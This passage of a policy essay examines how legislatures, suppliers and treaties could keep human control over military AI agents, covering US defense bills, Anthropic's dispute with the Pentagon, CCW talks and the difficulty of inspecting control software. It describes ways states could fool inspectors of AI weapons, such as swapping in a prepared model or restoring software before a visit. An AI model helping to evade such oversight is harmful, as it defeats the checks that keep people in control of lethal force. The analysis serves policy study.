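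O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the defense bill meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association says the committee's text includes substantial parts of a bill Kelly wrote with Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, but that most of the text follows a proposal by two other Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Its wording may therefore differ from Kelly's.

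Kelly's own bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, has strong testing requirements. The test office would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision before it could enter service. The office would have to include an independent red team that jams and deceives the weapon, and testers would have to repeat their tests after any significant software update. Such testing could have exposed the faulty clock in the bridge example. The bill would also require reports when a system selected the wrong target but no attack followed, and it would protect operators who report concerns.

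The bill's duties on human control are weaker. Designers would have to let operators supervise and stop a weapon "when appropriate given system design", a phrase that appears four times. A manufacturer that built a drone without a radio link could argue that an abort order was inappropriate for that design. The bill also defines the use of force as "kinetic", so its central duty would not cover an agent that shuts down a power station with a cyberattack. Although an uncertified weapon could not enter service, the bill sets no penalty for a unit that hides an incident.

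Another proposal, Sen. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would also set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive exempts from senior review.

The House bill would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems across the Defense Department, from development and procurement to operation. A House subcommittee proposed the programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would cover vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so testers could report the faulty clock before any drone flew with it. The same bill would create a framework to deploy AI models faster. The Senate committee's bill also contains restrictions while calling for a department-wide system to deploy AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee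 Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

Neither bill would work without enough staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. If ten weapons each received a significant update every month, the office would have to supervise up to 120 retests a year. An understaffed office would either delay the updates or approve them after superficial tests.

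Congress can punish officials who ignore it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such measures work better against late reports than against badly designed agents, because legislators can easily see when a report is late.

None of these provisions was law in early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a combined bill on government funding and possibly defence policy, while negotiations on the text continued (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). The main public dispute was over money for the war against Iran, and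 it was unclear which AI provisions would survive. Even provisions approved by a committee may be dropped. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the Senate bill's authorisation of a new command for autonomous systems will remain.

### Can a supplier enforce limits?

A company that supplies an AI model can limit its use through a contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested both methods.

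According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk in notices sent under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

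The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with military operations. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had used a law meant for hostile foreign actors against an American company.

The courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does. They thought that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon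 could reasonably fear that the company might stop the model from doing authorised work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the risks the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction matters for enforcement because an army can plan around a restriction it knows about, but not around a hidden one that takes effect during a battle.

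On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three reversals are little evidence of how often the court refuses such requests. It is unclear whether the court has decided whether to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, although the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

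Other laboratories accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses. In February 2025, Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI published an extract of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition adds little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and keep control of its safety software. These measures would limit use in practice, but under the appeals court's reasoning the Pentagon might treat that software as a supply chain risk too.

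The dispute suggests that one company's contract can't enforce a limit that the military rejects, as long as other companies offer similar models. Even if Anthropic had kept its terms, they would have left many important uses uncovered. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not cover an agent that nominates hundreds of targets for people to approve, as Claude reportedly helped to do in the war against Iran. A supplier may also have no access to records of how forces use its model on a classified network, so it might never discover a breach.

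One fair objection to suppliers having this power is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Another is that soldiers could die if a model refuses an urgent request. It would be better for Congress to set the limits. If a law required human control over target selection, a contract for "all lawful uses" would include that requirement, whichever company supplied the model.

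### What states decided in Geneva

In September, the CCW's expert group agreed on elements for an instrument but did not settle its legal status, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's Seventh Review Conference agreed that the group should spend two years developing an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to a second Anews report.

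The word "elaborate" was a compromise. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, but some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that compares press reports, reports that the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The two-year deadline is therefore closer to what treaty supporters wanted, and the open legal status is closer to the American position.

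Russia also opposed binding rules. Its procedural objections led the conference to cancel some formal sessions. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was deliberately delaying the talks, whereas the American delegates wanted a text that everyone could accept. These diplomats were on the other side of the negotiations from Russia, but the cancelled sessions support their account.

More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one. Campaigners had asked for more, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate prohibitions and controls. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the agreement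 reached at the UN talks "watered-down", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" that kept a binding agreement possible.

Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, so wide support isn't enough to pass a proposal there. The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October its disarmament committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC statement that Anews quotes. Fewer states pressed for binding rules in Geneva, partly because many UN members haven't joined the CCW. Some of the 163 may also want a non-binding instrument.

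The Assembly could start its own treaty negotiations if talks in the CCW fail. It did something similar in 2013, when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference. More than 110 states have joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise bind many countries that buy such weapons but leave out two of the most important producers.

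Even a binding CCW protocol might not provide for inspections. The convention has no inspectors, and Nakamitsu said procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out its existing rules. Agents that only propose targets for a person to approve would also fall outside the September elements.

### Why control software is hard to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what successful verification needs. Since 1997 it has required its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the stocks, take samples and watch the destruction. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

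They could do this because a thousand tonnes of nerve agent, being a physical substance, needs tanks, guards and lorries, and leaves traces that a laboratory can identify. By contrast, a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks without it can have the same body, camera and processor, and may differ in only one software setting. Counting drones therefore doesn't reveal how much control people have over them.

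Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly removed the approval step from 50. An inspector who checked the software on 20 randomly chosen drones would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 50, which might be enough to deter cheating. But with a day's warning, the state's technicians could restore the approved software before the inspector arrived and remove it afterwards, and the chance of detection would fall to almost zero. A large chemical stockpile would be harder to move and hide.

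Frequent updates cause a similar problem for honest states. If a force replaces its model every 30 days and an international evaluation takes 60, the results will describe a model from two versions ago.

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle to enforcement. To check the limits on an armed drone, inspectors might need to know what it recognises as a launcher, how it responds to jamming and when it breaks off an attack. An enemy with the same information could disguise its launchers or make the drones retreat. A state may therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection even if it is complying with the limits.

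A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could reduce this problem. Any change to the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its approved software with a neutral body without revealing the software. After a disputed strike, investigators could check whether the version the state showed them was the one it had registered. If the drone also sent fingerprints of its log to the same body, the state could not rewrite the log later without detection. However, the fingerprints would not prove that the registered version was running on that drone, or that that version was safe.

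Chemical weapons inspectors also balance secrecy and access through *managed access*, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment while inspectors look for evidence of a breach. For an AI agent, the host could keep the model on its own sealed computer and let inspectors submit test cases. They might order the agent to stop 299 times and see only whether it obeyed. The host could still connect them to a specially prepared model, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one the host's forces use.

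Even good physical evidence has not guaranteed enforcement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, yet investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to Syrian forces. Members can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site at short notice, but none ever has. Inspectors of AI agents would face the same political reluctance with much weaker evidence.

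### What governments could do without inspectors

*Shared test standards* are probably the easiest measure to start with. States could agree on how to test whether an agent stops when ordered, including with a jammed link and false data, without revealing their results. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to publish its test standards within 18 months of the bill becoming law, in unclassified form where possible. Allies could adopt them, and other countries could point out gaps. A common test would keep honest states from using "tested" to mean completely different things, though a state could still lie about its results.

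*Incident notification* could stop a malfunction from looking like an attack. If an agent strays into another country's military network, the state that launched it could report which machines it reached and how to remove it. States would have to send the notice quickly, perhaps within 24 hours, and before they were certain of the facts. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack. A government would also have to admit to spying, so it might report only incidents the other side was likely to discover anyway.

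A *hotline* lets leaders ask questions as well as receive notices, but only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 would be more useful if both sides rehearsed using it and named officials who must respond, even during a dispute.

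*Export conditions* have more force because the seller can withhold something the buyer needs. A government could refuse to sell armed drones unless the buyer trained its operators, accepted software limits on targets and time, kept logs and let the seller examine them after an incident. It could stop supplying updates and spare parts if the buyer broke the terms. The United States already checks how some foreign buyers store and use its weapons.

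As with Anthropic's contract, a buyer that dislikes these conditions can turn to another seller. The conditions work best when the main exporters agree on a common minimum. The chemical convention sets one by barring members from selling the most dangerous chemicals to countries that haven't joined. Software is harder to control than chemicals or drones. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, no exporter can take it back, and an armed group can install it on a commercial drone.

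Sahoo also proposes that states publish statistics on their control scores. Averages would reveal little about any particular weapon, but they are also a poor measure of control. In AMAGF, an agent that releases five weapons on a budget of 10 has an irreversibility score of 0.5. If its commander raises the budget to 50, the score becomes 0.9, although the agent has done the same thing. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If 990 missions score 0.9 and ten score 0 because control is lost completely, the average is still 0.89.

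States would learn more from a few simple counts, such as how often agents failed to obey an order to stop, how many attacks fell outside the commander's limits, and how many incidents investigators closed without finding a cause. Outsiders couldn't confirm every figure, but a state that reported no unlawful strikes while journalists documented several would damage its credibility, and its legislators could ask for the records.

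### Which domain is easiest to check?

The answer depends on whether the person checking works for the same government.

| Domain | What an auditor inside the state could check | What another government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Time-stamped estimates and source records | Almost nothing |
| Conventional | Limits, logs and installed software | Wreckage, and the time and place of strikes |
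| Cyber | Target lists, numbers of copies and clean-up records | Code left on its own machines |
| Nuclear | Launch procedures, and links between warning and launch computers | Published policy, and perhaps demonstrations |

Limits on conventional operations are the easiest to check from outside. If a state announces that its drones never attack more than 40 minutes after launch, a strike two hours after launch would contradict that claim. Satellites, witnesses and wreckage can provide evidence. It is harder to establish what role humans played, as the drone with no antenna in Zaporizhzhia showed.

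Limits on cyber weapons can sometimes be checked because the victim may have a copy of the program. Researchers who analyzed Stuxnet's code found its expiry date and its limit on infections. An agent that erases itself would leave less evidence, and its victim might not be able to tell which state sent it.

The nuclear ban is relatively easy to audit at home, because there are few launch systems and their operators already follow strict procedures. An auditor with full access could check that no agent can send a launch order. A broad ban would take more work to check, because the auditor would also have to trace how software filters warnings and prepares options. A demonstration for a foreign government could show officers turning keys, but it could not rule out a hidden connection that bypasses them. A foreign government's inability to check matters more here than in any other domain, because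 the first clear evidence of a breach might be a launch, and no sanction could repair the harm.

Intelligence is the hardest domain to check. Another government can observe a strike, but it can't see the estimate that led to it, or tell whether an analyst made her own judgement first or whether three reports came from one informant. States won't show foreign inspectors records that identify their sources. Even a domestic reviewer may have a complete set of time-stamped entries and still not know whether the analyst thought about any of them. Enforcement therefore depends on auditors who have clearance to trace the sources, can test analysts with planted errors, and don't need permission from the unit they are investigating.
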